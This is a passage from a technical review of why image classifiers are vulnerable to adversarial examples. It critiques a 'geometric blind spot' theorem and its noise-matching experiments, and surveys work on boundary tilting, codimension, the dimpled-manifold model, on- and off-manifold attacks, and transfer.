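The proof uses a simple model in which the input has two parts. The signal s is what the task is really about, and the nuisance n is something that helps to predict the label but ought not to matter, such as a scanner artefact in a medical image. In simplified notation, s and n are independent standard normal variables and the label is a number:

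y = s + ρn + e

The coefficient ρ sets how strongly the nuisance predicts the label, and e is unpredictable noise. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The predictor with the smallest mean squared error is f*(x) = s + ρn. A predictor that ignored the nuisance would have an error larger by exactly ρ², so minimising the population risk keeps the nuisance.
2. The output of f* has slope ρ along the nuisance. If n rises by a small amount t, the output rises by ρt.
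3. Now split the network into an encoder φ, which turns the input into an internal representation, and a decoder h, which turns the representation into an answer. Let L be the decoder's Lipschitz constant. To move the output by ρt, the representation has to move by at least ρt/L.
4. Add random Gaussian noise δ with standard deviation σ to every input coordinate. The noise along the nuisance alone moves the representation by a mean squared distance of at least σ²ρ²/L², for small σ. Noise in other directions can only add to this.

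The result is a floor under the drift, meaning the mean squared distance that the representation moves:

E‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖² ≈ σ² E‖J‖² ≥ σ²ρ²/L²

J is the encoder's Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each part of the representation changes with each input coordinate, and ‖J‖² is the sum of its squared entries. With ρ = 0.1, σ = 0.1 and L = 1, the floor is 0.0001. The formula for the floor includes neither the number of training examples nor the size of the network. Rajput therefore argues that more data, larger models and longer training cannot remove this "geometric blind spot".

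### How much the theorem proves

The floor depends on the scale of the network's representation. If the encoder divides every number in the representation by ten and the decoder first multiplies them by ten, the network's outputs stay the same, and so do its adversarial examples. But L becomes ten times as large, and the floor and the drift both become a hundred times smaller. Rajput (2026) acknowledges in a footnote to a companion paper, *The Matching Principle*, that such rescaling changes the Jacobian without changing any prediction, and fixes the scale separately.

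Multiplying both sides by L² removes the dependence on units and leaves only the result of step 2, that the best predictor has a slope of at least ρ along the nuisance. The split into encoder and decoder adds no information about the network's behaviour.

A slope of ρ on the nuisance need not make a predictor fragile. If ρ = 0.1 and an attacker can move the input by a Euclidean distance r, the attacker can shift the best predictor's output by at most r√(1 + ρ²), or about 1.005r, compared with r for a predictor that ignores the nuisance. The nuisance therefore makes the attack about half a percent stronger, and nearly all of the shift comes from changing the signal.

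The nuisance matters much more if it is spread thinly over many pixels and the budget limits the change to each pixel. Suppose the signal is a single input and the nuisance is an even mixture of 3,072 others. With a budget of ε per input, the attacker can shift the output by ε(1 + 0.1 × √3,072), or about 6.5ε, compared with ε if the predictor ignored the nuisance. So the objective can produce a fragile predictor if the data contain predictive patterns spread this thinly. The non-robust-features account starts from the premise that they do, but the theorem doesn't show this.

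The published statement of the theorem also differs from its proof. The stated floor is σ²ρ²C(P)/L², where C(P) is the strength of the signal multiplied by its variance, but C(P) is missing from the last line of the proof sketch. According to the appendix, C(P) is an artefact of notation and equals 1 in the model used. With other signal strengths, the stated formula can be wrong. For example, if signal and nuisance both have weight 2 and L = 1, the formula gives a floor of 16σ², but an encoder that computes the best prediction drifts by only 8σ².

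The extension beyond the Gaussian model has a more serious problem. Rajput's general definition of a nuisance is a feature that predicts the label but adds no information once the signal is known. For example, grass in the background might help to identify cows, but if the animal's shape settles the label, the grass adds nothing. The predictor that minimises the population risk then ignores the grass, so it has no slope along that direction. The Gaussian model doesn't fit this definition, because its nuisance still helps to predict the label after the signal is known. The general version of the floor is proportional to the gain from using the whole input rather than the signal alone. When the input consists only of signal and nuisance, the definition makes that gain zero, so the floor is also zero.

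Real networks may well use the grass anyway, because it might be easier to learn from a limited sample or the training procedure might find it first. But then the cause would be the sample or the training procedure, not the objective.

The first version of the paper claims much more than it proves. Its abstract says the result holds "across proper scoring rules, architectures, and dataset sizes", and its introduction adds that standard augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) cannot close the blind spot. A revised version drops "Necessary" from the title and limits the theorem to the linear Gaussian model. In the companion paper, Rajput says that its coverage theorems hold for a linear model and that its results for deep networks are experimental. The companion paper also says that classical noise training already fixes the problem to a good approximation.

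### Penalising sensitivity

The classical fix is to add random noise to the training inputs. For a linear predictor w · x with squared error, the effect is easy to calculate:

E[(w · (x + δ) − y)²] = E[(w · x − y)²] + σ²‖w‖²

The noise adds a penalty on the predictor's slope. Rajput traces this result to Bishop's 1995 work and argues that researchers should use such a penalty by default.

*The Matching Principle* examines what happens when the penalty covers only some directions. Imagine points in a plane whose labels depend only on their height, and suppose that after deployment the inputs wobble sideways. Ordinary training does not penalise sideways sensitivity. In Rajput's linear model, a penalty of weight λ on a direction divides the slope along it by 1 + 2λ, so a weight of 1 cuts the slope to a third and the squared drift to a ninth. But if the penalty omits the sideways direction, the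 slope there stays the same however large λ is. Penalising every direction equally avoids this, but it also flattens the response to height, which the network needs. The theorem covers the drift and does not quantify the resulting loss of accuracy.

Training with noise that covers every direction is still not enough to stop an attacker. On a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation along a linear predictor's weights shifts the output about 55 times as much as typical random noise of the same length. The squared error from such an attack is therefore about 3,000 times the penalty that noise training imposes. This fits Goodfellow and colleagues' finding that training on random noise gives little protection. It also limits what the blind-spot theorem can explain, because the theorem's drift is an average over random noise, which ordinary networks withstand comparatively well.

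### The vision-transformer experiment

Rajput tested the theory mainly on a small vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. A vision transformer is a network that cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another. The proposed repair, noise matching, runs each image through the network with and without Gaussian noise, and the training loss includes a penalty on the squared distance between the two representations. Rajput caps the penalty at 30% of the ordinary loss and estimates that training takes about 1.3 times as long.

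Rajput's proof that Gaussian noise reduces sensitivity equally in all directions relies only on the noise being uncorrelated between coordinates and having the same variance in each. Moving every pixel up or down by σ at random would therefore also work, although Rajput presents Gaussian noise as the only kind that does.

To compare the networks, Rajput introduced the Trajectory Deviation Index, a layout score that measures how far noise moves the representation relative to the representation's size. For a network with K layers, where φₖ(x) is the representation after layer k, it is

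score(σ) = (1/K) Σₖ E‖φₖ(x + δ) − φₖ(x)‖² / E‖φₖ(x)‖²

A lower score means a more stable representation. Dividing by size keeps the score unchanged under the rescaling trick. But if a layer adds a large constant to its representation and the next layer subtracts it, the score falls even though the network's answers stay the same.

The table gives the main results. Virtual adversarial training pushes the network toward giving the same output for an image and for a slightly altered copy, chosen to change that output as much as possible. The last column shows how much accuracy remains under noise of σ = 0.1 when a simple classifier takes the output of the network's sixth layer as its input.

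| Training | Clean accuracy | Layout score, σ = 0.01 | Layout score, σ = 0.1 | Jacobian norm | Accuracy kept under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 1.093 | 1.584 | 34.58 | 76.8% |
| Virtual adversarial | 80% | 1.276 | 1.524 | 5.01 | 85.8% |
| Noise without matching | 81% | 1.074 | 1.262 | 13.09 | 93.7% |
| Noise matching | 81% | 0.904 | 1.050 | 8.08 | 91.6% |
| Adversarial, ε = 4/255 | 72% | 1.336 | 1.462 | 2.91 | 94.8% |

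Adversarial training has the smallest Jacobian norm but the worst layout score at σ = 0.01. Rajput interprets this to mean that it shifts sensitivity from the direction of the attack into other directions. On this view, adversarial training hides the geometric flaw, whereas noise matching repairs it.

The balloon explanation conflicts with Rajput's own mathematics. For small random noise, the expected squared drift is σ²‖J‖², which depends on the total sensitivity and not on how it is spread. A network with slopes of 1 and 1 in two directions drifts as much as one with slopes of √2 and 0. Moving sensitivity between directions therefore can't raise the average drift, and in this experiment the Jacobian norm fell to a twelfth of its original value. Adversarial training did better than noise matching on the quantity that the theorem bounds, although that comparison has the problem of units described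 above. The two measures must disagree for some other reason, such as the averaging over layers or the division by size.

The scores are also hard to reconcile with the formula. Any continuous network's score must fall to zero as the noise does, roughly in proportion to σ². Yet the ordinary network's score rises only from 1.093 at σ = 0.01 to 1.215 at σ = 0.05, although the noise variance grows 25-fold. A score of about 1 would mean that barely visible noise moves the representation by roughly its own length, but noise of σ = 0.05 lowers the network's accuracy by only about four points. Most of the score at σ = 0.01 therefore seems to come from something other than the noise.

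The rise in the score as noise increases may be a fairer measure. From σ = 0.01 to σ = 0.1, the score rises by 0.49 for ordinary training, 0.15 for noise matching and 0.13 for adversarial training, so the last two are about equally stable by this measure. Results from the classifier applied to the sixth layer are similar, since the adversarially trained network keeps the largest share of its accuracy despite having the worst layout score.

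Ismalej and Cloninger (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, trained simple networks on MNIST, either in the ordinary way or with one of three kinds of adversarial training, and tracked their representations across epochs. Adversarial training changed how the networks organised the data, but ranking the defences by robust accuracy could give the opposite order to ranking them by how stable their representations were. This is another reason not to treat a stable representation as a sign of robustness.

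The statistical evidence is thin too. Rajput gives no error bars for the layout scores. Rajput also tried noise matching on six other tasks, and the headline results for all seven come from a single random seed. Rajput cites three earlier papers on penalising a network's Jacobian directly but doesn't include a network trained that way in the comparison, so it is unclear whether noise matching does anything that older methods don't.

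### Weak attacks

Only one of Rajput's experiments on this network bears directly on adversarial examples. It used the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, and gave these accuracies:

| Training | Clean | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.4% | 47.3% | 45.4% | 44.5% |
| Virtual adversarial | 79.7% | 63.4% | 46.7% | 23.6% |
| Noise without matching | 80.5% | 57.9% | 48.8% | 44.7% |
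| Noise matching | 81.5% | 60.7% | 50.8% | 45.3% |

At the largest budget, noise matching was less than one point ahead of ordinary training, while repeated runs differed by about three points. The ordinary network kept more of its clean accuracy, 63% compared with 56% for noise matching.

The ordinary network's results also suggest that the attack was failing. Quadrupling the budget from 1/255 to 4/255 lowered the network's accuracy by fewer than three points. Rajput attributes the network's 44.5% to its low clean accuracy, which leaves the attack less to exploit, but a stronger attack would probably have reduced accuracy much more. The standard network tested by Salvatore and colleagues had higher clean accuracy and a robust accuracy of 0%, though at a budget of 8/255. A single-step attack follows the slope of the loss at the original image and can easily miss a nearby error that many small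 steps would find.

The experiment can't support the stronger claim that the blind spot explains adversarial vulnerability. The attack table has no row for the adversarially trained network, so it can't show whether the network with the worst layout score is also the most fragile. Rajput also excludes adversarial robustness from the scope of noise matching, which is meant for shifts such as sensor noise.

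### Was the sensitivity necessary?

Noise matching helps against random noise. In another of Rajput's experiments, an 18-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way was 40.0% accurate under noise of σ = 0.1, and noise matching raised this to 80.4%. It also raised the network's accuracy on clean images from 87.2% to 93.4%, and the vision transformer's by about eleven points.

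These gains are evidence against the theorem as an explanation of the experiments. In the theorem, the network is sensitive to the nuisance because that sensitivity lowers the population risk, so removing it must raise the risk. If ordinary training had reached the minimum of the population risk, no added penalty could have lowered it further. Accuracy differs from loss, but that difference is unlikely to explain a gain of eleven points. The ordinary networks seem to have had a lot of sensitivity that did not help them classify new images. Limited data or an imperfect search for parameters could have caused this sensitivity, and more data might reduce it.

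Most of the improvement came from adding noise to the training images, and the matching penalty contributed little. Training with noise alone raised the vision transformer's accuracy under noise of σ = 0.1 from 53.3% to 74.9%, and adding the penalty raised it to 75.6%. On chest X-rays, the penalty appears to have reduced accuracy. Average accuracy across various changes to the images was 84.2% with ordinary training, 86.4% with noise alone and 83.3% with the penalty added.

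An experiment on language is closer to a test of the objective, because it measures the same model before and after training on labels. Rajput took BERT, a language model trained on general text, and trained it further to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Replacing words with synonyms moved the original model's representation by 0.0244 on average. This average rose 54% to 0.0375 after ordinary training on the labels. After noise matching, it was 0.0033.

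But training on labels may have enlarged all distances in the representation. Rajput also reports a ratio that allows for this, the movement caused by paraphrases divided by the movement caused by changes of meaning. It fell from 0.765 to 0.681 with ordinary training, and to 0.633 with noise matching. The model therefore became less sensitive to paraphrases, relative to changes of meaning, when it learned the labels.

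The same ratio counts against the claim that larger models have a worse blind spot. It was 0.860, 0.765 and 0.742 in language models with 66, 110 and 340 million parameters, respectively. By the ratio's definition, a value below 1 means that meaning affects the representation more than wording does, and the decline means that the larger models were less sensitive to wording relative to meaning. Rajput instead takes any value below 1 to mean that wording has the larger effect, and treats the decline as a worsening.

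### Training for geometry layer by layer

A more direct test is to put geometry into the objective and see whether robustness improves. Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, did this with a method they call geometry-aware learning. It trains a network one layer at a time, and freezes each layer before moving on to the next. Each hidden layer has its own loss:

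loss = | d_F / d_B − α | + β · (classification loss)

Here d_F is the squared distance between the representations of images from different classes, and d_B is the squared distance between those of images from the same class. The target α is slightly above 1. In one of the smaller experiments it is 1.1, so images from different classes should be about 10% further apart, in squared distance, than images from the same class. The researchers compute the classification loss using a temporary output layer with random, fixed weights, and discard this layer once the hidden layer is trained.

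Ren and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 units on MNIST and on a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, and averaged the results over ten runs. On clean images, the geometry-aware network was about as accurate as one trained end to end in the ordinary way. It lost accuracy more slowly under both the fast gradient sign attack and Gaussian noise, and its deeper layers were more robust than its earlier ones.

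They also split the variation in each layer's representations across images into independent directions, and ranked the directions by how much variation each accounted for. The variation fell away faster among the lower-ranked directions in the geometry-aware network than in the ordinary one. Ren and colleagues take this as a sign of a smoother representation, in which nearby inputs produce similar responses. The geometry-aware network's variation also became concentrated in fewer directions from one layer to the next.

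This experiment is better evidence that the choice of objective affects robustness than the blind-spot theorem is, because the researchers changed the objective and measured the network's answers under attack. It doesn't show that ordinary training discards geometry altogether. Ren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which end-to-end training also separated the classes inside the network. The two training methods may differ in how much they separate the classes at each layer, or in what they do to the variation within a class.

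Besides the distance term, the geometry-aware network also had layer-by-layer training and random output layers, and any of the three could have made it more robust. The fast attack is weak here because it relies on slopes. The hidden units use a function that flattens out for large inputs, so the slopes may be too small to guide the attack even when an adversarial example is close by. The results with Gaussian noise don't have this problem, but random noise is much easier to resist than an attack. Adding the distance term to ordinary end-to-end training, and then attacking the network with many small steps, would give a clearer answer.

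## Do adversarial perturbations leave the data manifold?

The training loss constrains a network only where natural images lie, so a network that classifies every point on the data manifold correctly can still misclassify points just off it. According to the geometric account, adversarial perturbations are small steps into this unconstrained region.

Most perturbations that attacks find point almost entirely off the manifold. But so does random noise, because nearly all directions are off-manifold, so this is weaker evidence for the off-manifold account than it may seem. Adversarial examples also exist on the manifold, though they usually require a larger change to the image. The account's biggest problem is that it doesn't explain transfer, because it gives no reason for different networks to fail in the same off-manifold direction.

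### A line in a plane

Suppose each input is a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂) and all the data lie on the line x₂ = 0, with one class at x₁ = 1 and the other at x₁ = −1. The classifier is

sign(x₁ + k · x₂)

for some number k. Since x₂ is zero for every natural input, the score is always 1 or −1, and the classifier is right on all the data whatever k is. The loss is also the same for every k, and more data on the line would not change that.

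The distance from each data point to the boundary, however, is 1/√(1 + k²), which falls from 1 when k = 0 to about 0.1 when k = 10. With k = 10, the shortest route from the point (1, 0) to the boundary lowers x₁ by about 0.01 and x₂ by about 0.1, so the perturbation is almost perpendicular to the line containing the data. An attacker who had to stay on that line would need to move the point a full unit.

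*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* proposes this picture to resolve a paradox. Two classes of images seem well separated, yet every image has a close neighbour that the network puts in the other class. An earlier explanation was that the image space is full of tiny, rare pockets of error. The paper instead attributes the errors to a single boundary that separates the classes properly on the manifold but, off the manifold, runs close to the data.

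In two dimensions, random noise would cross the tilted boundary almost as easily as an attack. If the boundary instead tilted along only one of 3,071 off-manifold directions, random noise would typically have to be about 55 times as long as the attack to shift the score equally, as for the linear classifier with 3,072 inputs.

The example doesn't explain why a network would end up with k = 10 when k = 0 has the same loss. That depends on how training searches for parameters.

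### Codimension

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) turned the picture into a general theory. It gives each class its own manifold and defines the ε-tube as the set of all points within ε of a manifold. A classifier is robust if it labels every point in each tube correctly. The manifold may have only m dimensions, but the tube has all d dimensions of the input space, so labelling points correctly on the manifold is much easier than doing so throughout the tube. For CIFAR-10, the codimension, d − m, is over 3,000 by any of the usual estimates.

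If codimension matters, adding useless dimensions to the same images should make a network more fragile. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, tested this by adding grey borders to handwritten digits, which leaves the distances between the images unchanged. With wider borders, a smaller L2 perturbation was enough to lower a convolutional network's accuracy, until the effect levelled off. They also trained networks to tell dogs from churches at three resolutions. Going from 64 to 320 pixels a side multiplied the number of input values by 25, while the estimated dimension of the data hardly changed. The networks were about 99% accurate before the attack at every resolution, but they were more fragile at higher ones. Resolution also changes how much of the picture each filter covers, so the border experiment isolates the effect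 of codimension better.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also use codimension to explain why robustness requires so much data. Adversarial training covers only a ball of radius ε around each training image. To guarantee robustness, these balls would have to cover the tube around the data manifold, but in high codimension they miss nearly all of it.

The reason is that each ball narrows with height above the manifold. Along the manifold, it reaches a distance ε from its centre, but at height h it reaches only √(ε² − h²) sideways, which falls to zero at h = ε. In high codimension, nearly all of the tube's volume is close to its outer edge, just as most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface. With a codimension of 3,000, a typical point of the tube is at a height of about 0.9997ε, where each ball reaches only about a fortieth as far sideways as it does on the manifold.

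For n training images on a manifold of volume V, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that, if ε is small compared with the manifold's bends,

share of the tube inside the balls ≲ n · (2π / (d − m))^(m/2) · εᵐ / V

This share goes to zero as the codimension grows, for any fixed number of images. For example, suppose the manifold is flat, with m = 10 and d = 3,072, and the training images form a grid just dense enough that every natural image is within ε of one of them. By the exact form of the bound, the balls then contain at most about four trillionths of the tube. Covering the whole tube would take hundreds of billions of times as many images.

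The nearest-neighbour rule needs fewer training images. It gives each training image's label to the image's whole Voronoi cell, the region closer to that image than to any other. These cells extend far out at right angles to the manifold. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show that, for a pair of flat, parallel manifolds, guaranteeing robustness with balls takes at least 2^(m/2) times as many training images as the nearest-neighbour rule needs, which is 32 times as many for m = 10 and about 1,000 times for m = 20. In *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019), they then replaced the balls in adversarial training with Voronoi cells, which clearly improved on the best earlier results for MNIST and was competitive on CIFAR-10.

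The theorem is about guarantees, so it allows a network to do anything outside the balls. Real networks apply much of what they learn to that region too. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison classifies most new images correctly under attack, even though its training set is far too small to fill the tube. The theorem also doesn't explain why ordinary networks are fragile. In the line example, the tilted boundary comes within 0.1 of the data points, so a shortage of data points isn't the problem.

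### The dimpled-manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose a reason why the boundary runs so close to the data. They imagine a flat sheet halfway up a cube, with clusters of red and blue training points on it in a chessboard pattern. When they trained a network on such data, the boundary lay almost flat against the sheet, dipping slightly below the red clusters and rising slightly above the blue ones, instead of forming the vertical walls one might expect between the colours.

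On this account, training has two phases. In the clinging phase, which is usually fast, the boundary moves close to the manifold. Suppose the boundary starts well above the sheet, with the blue points on the correct side and the red points on the wrong side. Training pushes it down at the red points and leaves it alone at the blue ones. Where the boundary starts below the sheet, training pushes it up, so most of the pressure is towards the sheet. In the slower dimpling phase, the boundary develops shallow dimples that put each cluster on its correct side. The network also makes its score change steeply at right angles to the sheet, so that shallow dimples are enough to classify the training points confidently.

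The model accounts for several odd facts:

- An adversarial example can be very close to a photograph of a cat and still fall on the guacamole side of the boundary, because most of the points on that side are not pictures of guacamole at all.
- The perturbation looks like noise and not like guacamole, because it is roughly perpendicular to the direction in which real pictures of guacamole lie.
- Adversarial training makes the dimples deeper. This requires sharper bends in the boundary, which can cost accuracy on clean images.
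- With deeper dimples, leaving the sheet is no longer so much easier than moving along it. Attacks on robust networks should therefore change the image in ways that resemble the target class, as earlier experiments had found.

Shamir and colleagues could observe both phases in two and three dimensions. For CIFAR-10, they measured the average distance from test images to the boundary of a 50-layer network during training. The distance fell quickly in the first few epochs and then fluctuated without falling further. This fits the model only loosely, because the distance was already small before training began and the measurement doesn't show the boundary's shape.

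### Attacks on and off the manifold

Comparing attacks on and off the manifold requires an estimate of where the manifold is. Shamir and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. They slightly changed each number in an image's code, rebuilt the image, and recorded how it changed. These changes span a flat approximation to the manifold near that image. They then ran projected gradient descent three times: once without restriction, once with every step projected onto the flat approximation, and once with every step projected onto the directions perpendicular to it.

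The table gives the average L2 distance to an adversarial example, as a multiple of the distance for the unrestricted attack. The third column, which is not from the paper, gives the distance expected on the manifold if the network were equally sensitive to every direction and its score changed linearly. An attack limited to k of n directions would then have to go √(n/k) times as far as an unrestricted one.

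| Dataset | Manifold dimension / input dimension | Expected on the manifold with equal sensitivity | Measured on the manifold | Measured off the manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 / 784 | 7.0 | 3.6 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 / 3,072 | 4.9 | 6.2 | 1.01 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 / 150,528 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 1.02 |

An attacker who can move only along the manifold must go several times as far to fool the network. On CIFAR-10, the average distance rises from 0.30 to 1.87. Forbidding movement along the manifold makes almost no difference. But a network equally sensitive in all directions would give much the same results. It would also give values of 1.01 to 1.02 in the last column.

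Another measurement supports the same conclusion. Shamir and colleagues split ordinary perturbations into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. The part along the manifold produced only 8%, 4% and 2% of the change in the scores on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, respectively. Equal sensitivity would give 2%, 4% and 2%. CIFAR-10 was the only dataset on which the perturbations were closer to perpendicular to the manifold than random vectors are.

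These experiments therefore support the codimension argument better than they support the dimpled-manifold model. Off-manifold directions are easier to attack mainly because there are so many of them, and the experiments show little of the special steepness at right angles to the manifold that the dimpled-manifold model predicts. Equal sensitivity to on- and off-manifold directions is still a defect, because natural images hardly vary in off-manifold directions and a good classifier should have little reason to respond to them.

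The two kinds of perturbation look different, as the model predicts. In an attack meant to get a plane classified as a ship, the part of the perturbation along the manifold turned the grass under the plane blue, like the sea. An attack restricted to the manifold shortened and coloured a plane's wings to get it classified as a bird. The off-manifold perturbations looked like faint noise around the object.

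### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. For each adversarial image, they searched these transformations for the closest genuine image of the same letter in the same font. The closest one was almost always the original image, so the perturbation had left the manifold almost at a right angle. They found the same for EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold by a flat surface through each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

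Here too, random noise would give a similar result. The letters have six transformation settings and 784 pixels, so over 99% of a random perturbation's length would lie off the manifold.

Stutz and colleagues then searched for adversarial examples on the manifold. For the letters, they altered the transformation settings instead of the pixels. For the other datasets, they trained a generative model on each class and altered its latent code. They found such examples, but with considerably more difficulty than ordinary ones. The changes made visual sense, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8. Such changes can also turn an image into a real member of another class, so the researchers required the original label to remain the most likely one and used a separate generative model for each class to ensure this.

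More training data affected the two kinds of attack differently. As the training set grew from 250 images to 40,000, test error and the success rate of attacks that stayed on the manifold both fell, but the success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed. The average perturbation size on a dataset of faces led to the same conclusion. Stutz and colleagues infer that adversarial examples on the manifold are test errors found by deliberate search. Their result is among the best evidence for the geometric account, because extra natural images add information about directions along the manifold but almost none about directions off it.

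Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) conclude instead, in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, that attacks on the manifold succeed more often than attacks off it. In one experiment they perturbed the latent code of a generative model. On CIFAR-10 this reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 3.41%, compared with 5.39% for projected gradient descent on the pixels. On MNIST and ImageNet, however, the pixel attack reduced accuracy more. The comparison isn't fair, because a small change to the code can change the image much more than the pixel attack is allowed to.

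In their other experiment, Xiao and colleagues kept the perturbations within an L2 budget. For each CIFAR-10 class, they ranked directions by how much the training images vary along them. They treated the 500 directions with the most variation as on-manifold and the 500 with the least as off-manifold. The network's accuracy fell from 92.14% on clean images to 12% under an attack limited to the top 500 directions, 22% under one limited to the bottom 500, and 5.27% under one with no limit on direction. They report the same ordering for an adversarially trained network, but in the text they swap the figures for the top and bottom directions.

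This result is compatible with those of Shamir and Stutz. Xiao and colleagues compare equal numbers of directions, while the other two teams compare a few directions along the manifold with hundreds or thousands that lead off it. A network can be more sensitive to a typical on-manifold direction and still be easier to fool off the manifold, where the attacker has far more directions to combine. Even perturbations restricted to the 500 directions in which natural images vary least made the network wrong most of the time.

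### How the estimate changes the answer

Findings do conflict, however, on whether networks are more sensitive to changes along the manifold or off it. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) uses an autoencoder to estimate the manifold around each CIFAR-10 image, as Shamir and colleagues did. It then adds random noise of a fixed size, either along the manifold or at right angles to it. An ordinary 18-layer network's output changed more with the off-manifold noise, whereas Xiao and colleagues' ranking of directions suggests the reverse.

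The likely reason is that the two teams mean different things by the manifold. Xiao and colleagues use one flat, 500-dimensional region for a whole class. A curved surface of 20 dimensions can bend through hundreds of directions, so a flat region large enough to contain it consists mostly of points that are not natural images. An autoencoder follows the curve, but the researchers choose the length of its code. Shamir and colleagues chose 128 numbers for CIFAR-10, while the three methods Haldar and colleagues tried put the dimension at 9, 28 and 32. The same three methods gave 38, 13 and 15 for MNIST, so even which dataset has more dimensions depends on the method.

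An autoencoder can also reproduce images inaccurately. In Shamir and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the rebuilt image was on average 7.88 away from the original, about 26 times as far as the attack had to move it. The mean squared error they report implies a much smaller distance, roughly 0.55, but even that is larger than the attack distance. Their estimate of the manifold may still give the right directions near an image, but it can't show whether a particular adversarial example is on the manifold, because most of the original photographs would also count as off it.

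The most serious difficulty arises when a faint pattern separates the classes. Suppose that in the line example x₁ varies from image to image, while x₂ is always 0.05 in one class and −0.05 in the other. Then x₂ predicts the label perfectly, and an attacker can flip its sign with a change of 0.1. Because x₂ doesn't vary within a class, any method that estimates each class's manifold separately will count this attack as off-manifold, even though it moves the image towards the other class. A method that keeps only the directions with the most variation will probably do the same.

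Haldar and colleagues prove that, for a two-layer network, the off-manifold perturbation needed to cause an error shrinks towards zero in the L∞ norm as the codimension grows. In their model, however, each cluster of data has its own small, random offset in the off-manifold directions. The attack in the proof adds up these offsets, with a plus sign for clusters of one class and a minus sign for clusters of the other, so it works by reversing a faint pattern that predicts the label.

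### Transfer and class information

The geometric account explains well why a network can be both accurate and fragile, why random noise does so little harm, and why additional natural images barely help. It also fits the results of Srinivas and colleagues, who penalised the network's sensitivity during training. As they strengthened the penalty, the network's response to off-manifold noise fell first, while its response to noise along the manifold stayed about the same. Only very strong penalties reduced the response along the manifold, and accuracy then dropped sharply. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) had similarly conjectured that adversarial training removes the boundary's tilt along directions in which the data vary little.

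Transfer is much harder to explain. If the data don't constrain the tilt, different networks should tilt in nearly perpendicular directions. In the line example with k = 10 and 3,071 off-manifold directions, a perturbation just large enough to fool one network would typically shift another network's score by about 0.02, when a shift of 1 is needed to change the answer. There would also be no reason for two networks to give the same wrong label, as they often do.

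Shamir and colleagues call transfer the main problem their model leaves open. They hope the shape of the manifold will help explain it, since the shape is the same for every network. But the shape alone determines only which directions lead off the manifold, not which of those thousands of directions leads to "guacamole". *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) takes the opposite view, that the off-manifold part of a perturbation is specific to the network under attack and doesn't transfer, so its attack suppresses that part.

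Unconstrained tilt is a better explanation for the adversarial examples that don't transfer. These include Crawford and colleagues' adversarial bugs and the examples that Nakkiran (2019) constructed in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* to neither transfer nor carry information about the class. For the examples that do transfer, something must make different networks tilt the same way. A faint pattern such as x₂ = ±0.05 would do this, because every network trained on similar data could learn it.

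An experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, discussed by Shamir and colleagues, also gives direct evidence that perturbations can carry information about the class. Ilyas and colleagues changed pictures of one class until a network classified them as another, then trained a new network on the changed pictures with the wrong labels. The new network was trained only on cats labelled "guacamole" and guacamole labelled "cat", yet it classified a good share of ordinary test images correctly.

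In the dimpled-manifold explanation, the original boundary passes a distance ε below the cat images and ε above the guacamole images. The attack moves each cat image down by 2ε and each guacamole image up by 2ε. The new network's boundary then has to pass just above the lowered cats, now labelled "guacamole", and just below the raised guacamole. This puts it almost where the original boundary was, so ordinary cats are on the cat side.

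This explanation works in a picture with only one direction called "down". In an image space with thousands of off-manifold directions, the attack could push each cat in a different direction, and the new network would then learn nothing that applied to unseen cats. The explanation therefore requires "down" to be much the same direction from cat to cat. That direction must also be easier for the new network to learn than the rule that things that look like cats are guacamole. Shamir and colleagues say that their account need not contradict one based on non-robust features, and suggest that the off-manifold directions correspond to those features. But a direction in which natural images don't vary at all can't help to predict their labels. The two accounts can be combined only if natural images differ slightly from class to class in the directions that the attacks use.

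## Why does training miss robust solutions that exist?

In the example of data on a line in a plane, the tilted and untilted boundaries have the same training loss, so only the implicit bias of training can explain why a network would learn the fragile, tilted one. Networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights in the direction that reduces the loss.

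For small networks and simple data, researchers have proved that gradient descent leads to fragile networks even though robust ones exist. Some of this fragility comes from the random starting weights and fades as training continues. But most of the proofs concern weights that a network learns from its data. Networks trained on similar data would learn much the same weights, which could explain why adversarial examples transfer between them.

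### Weights that training leaves alone

A two-layer network is enough to show the effect. Each neuron j in its first layer outputs max(0, wⱼ · x + bⱼ), a rule called ReLU, so the neuron is silent on inputs where wⱼ · x + bⱼ is negative. The network's score is the sum of these outputs, each multiplied by a second-layer weight vⱼ. One step of plain gradient descent changes wⱼ by

Δwⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼ xᵢ

where cᵢⱼ depends on how strongly the neuron's output affects the loss on training example i, and is zero if the neuron is silent on that example. Every change to wⱼ is thus a weighted sum of training inputs. If those inputs all lie on a flat surface through the origin, so do the changes, and the part of wⱼ perpendicular to the surface keeps its random starting value however long training lasts.

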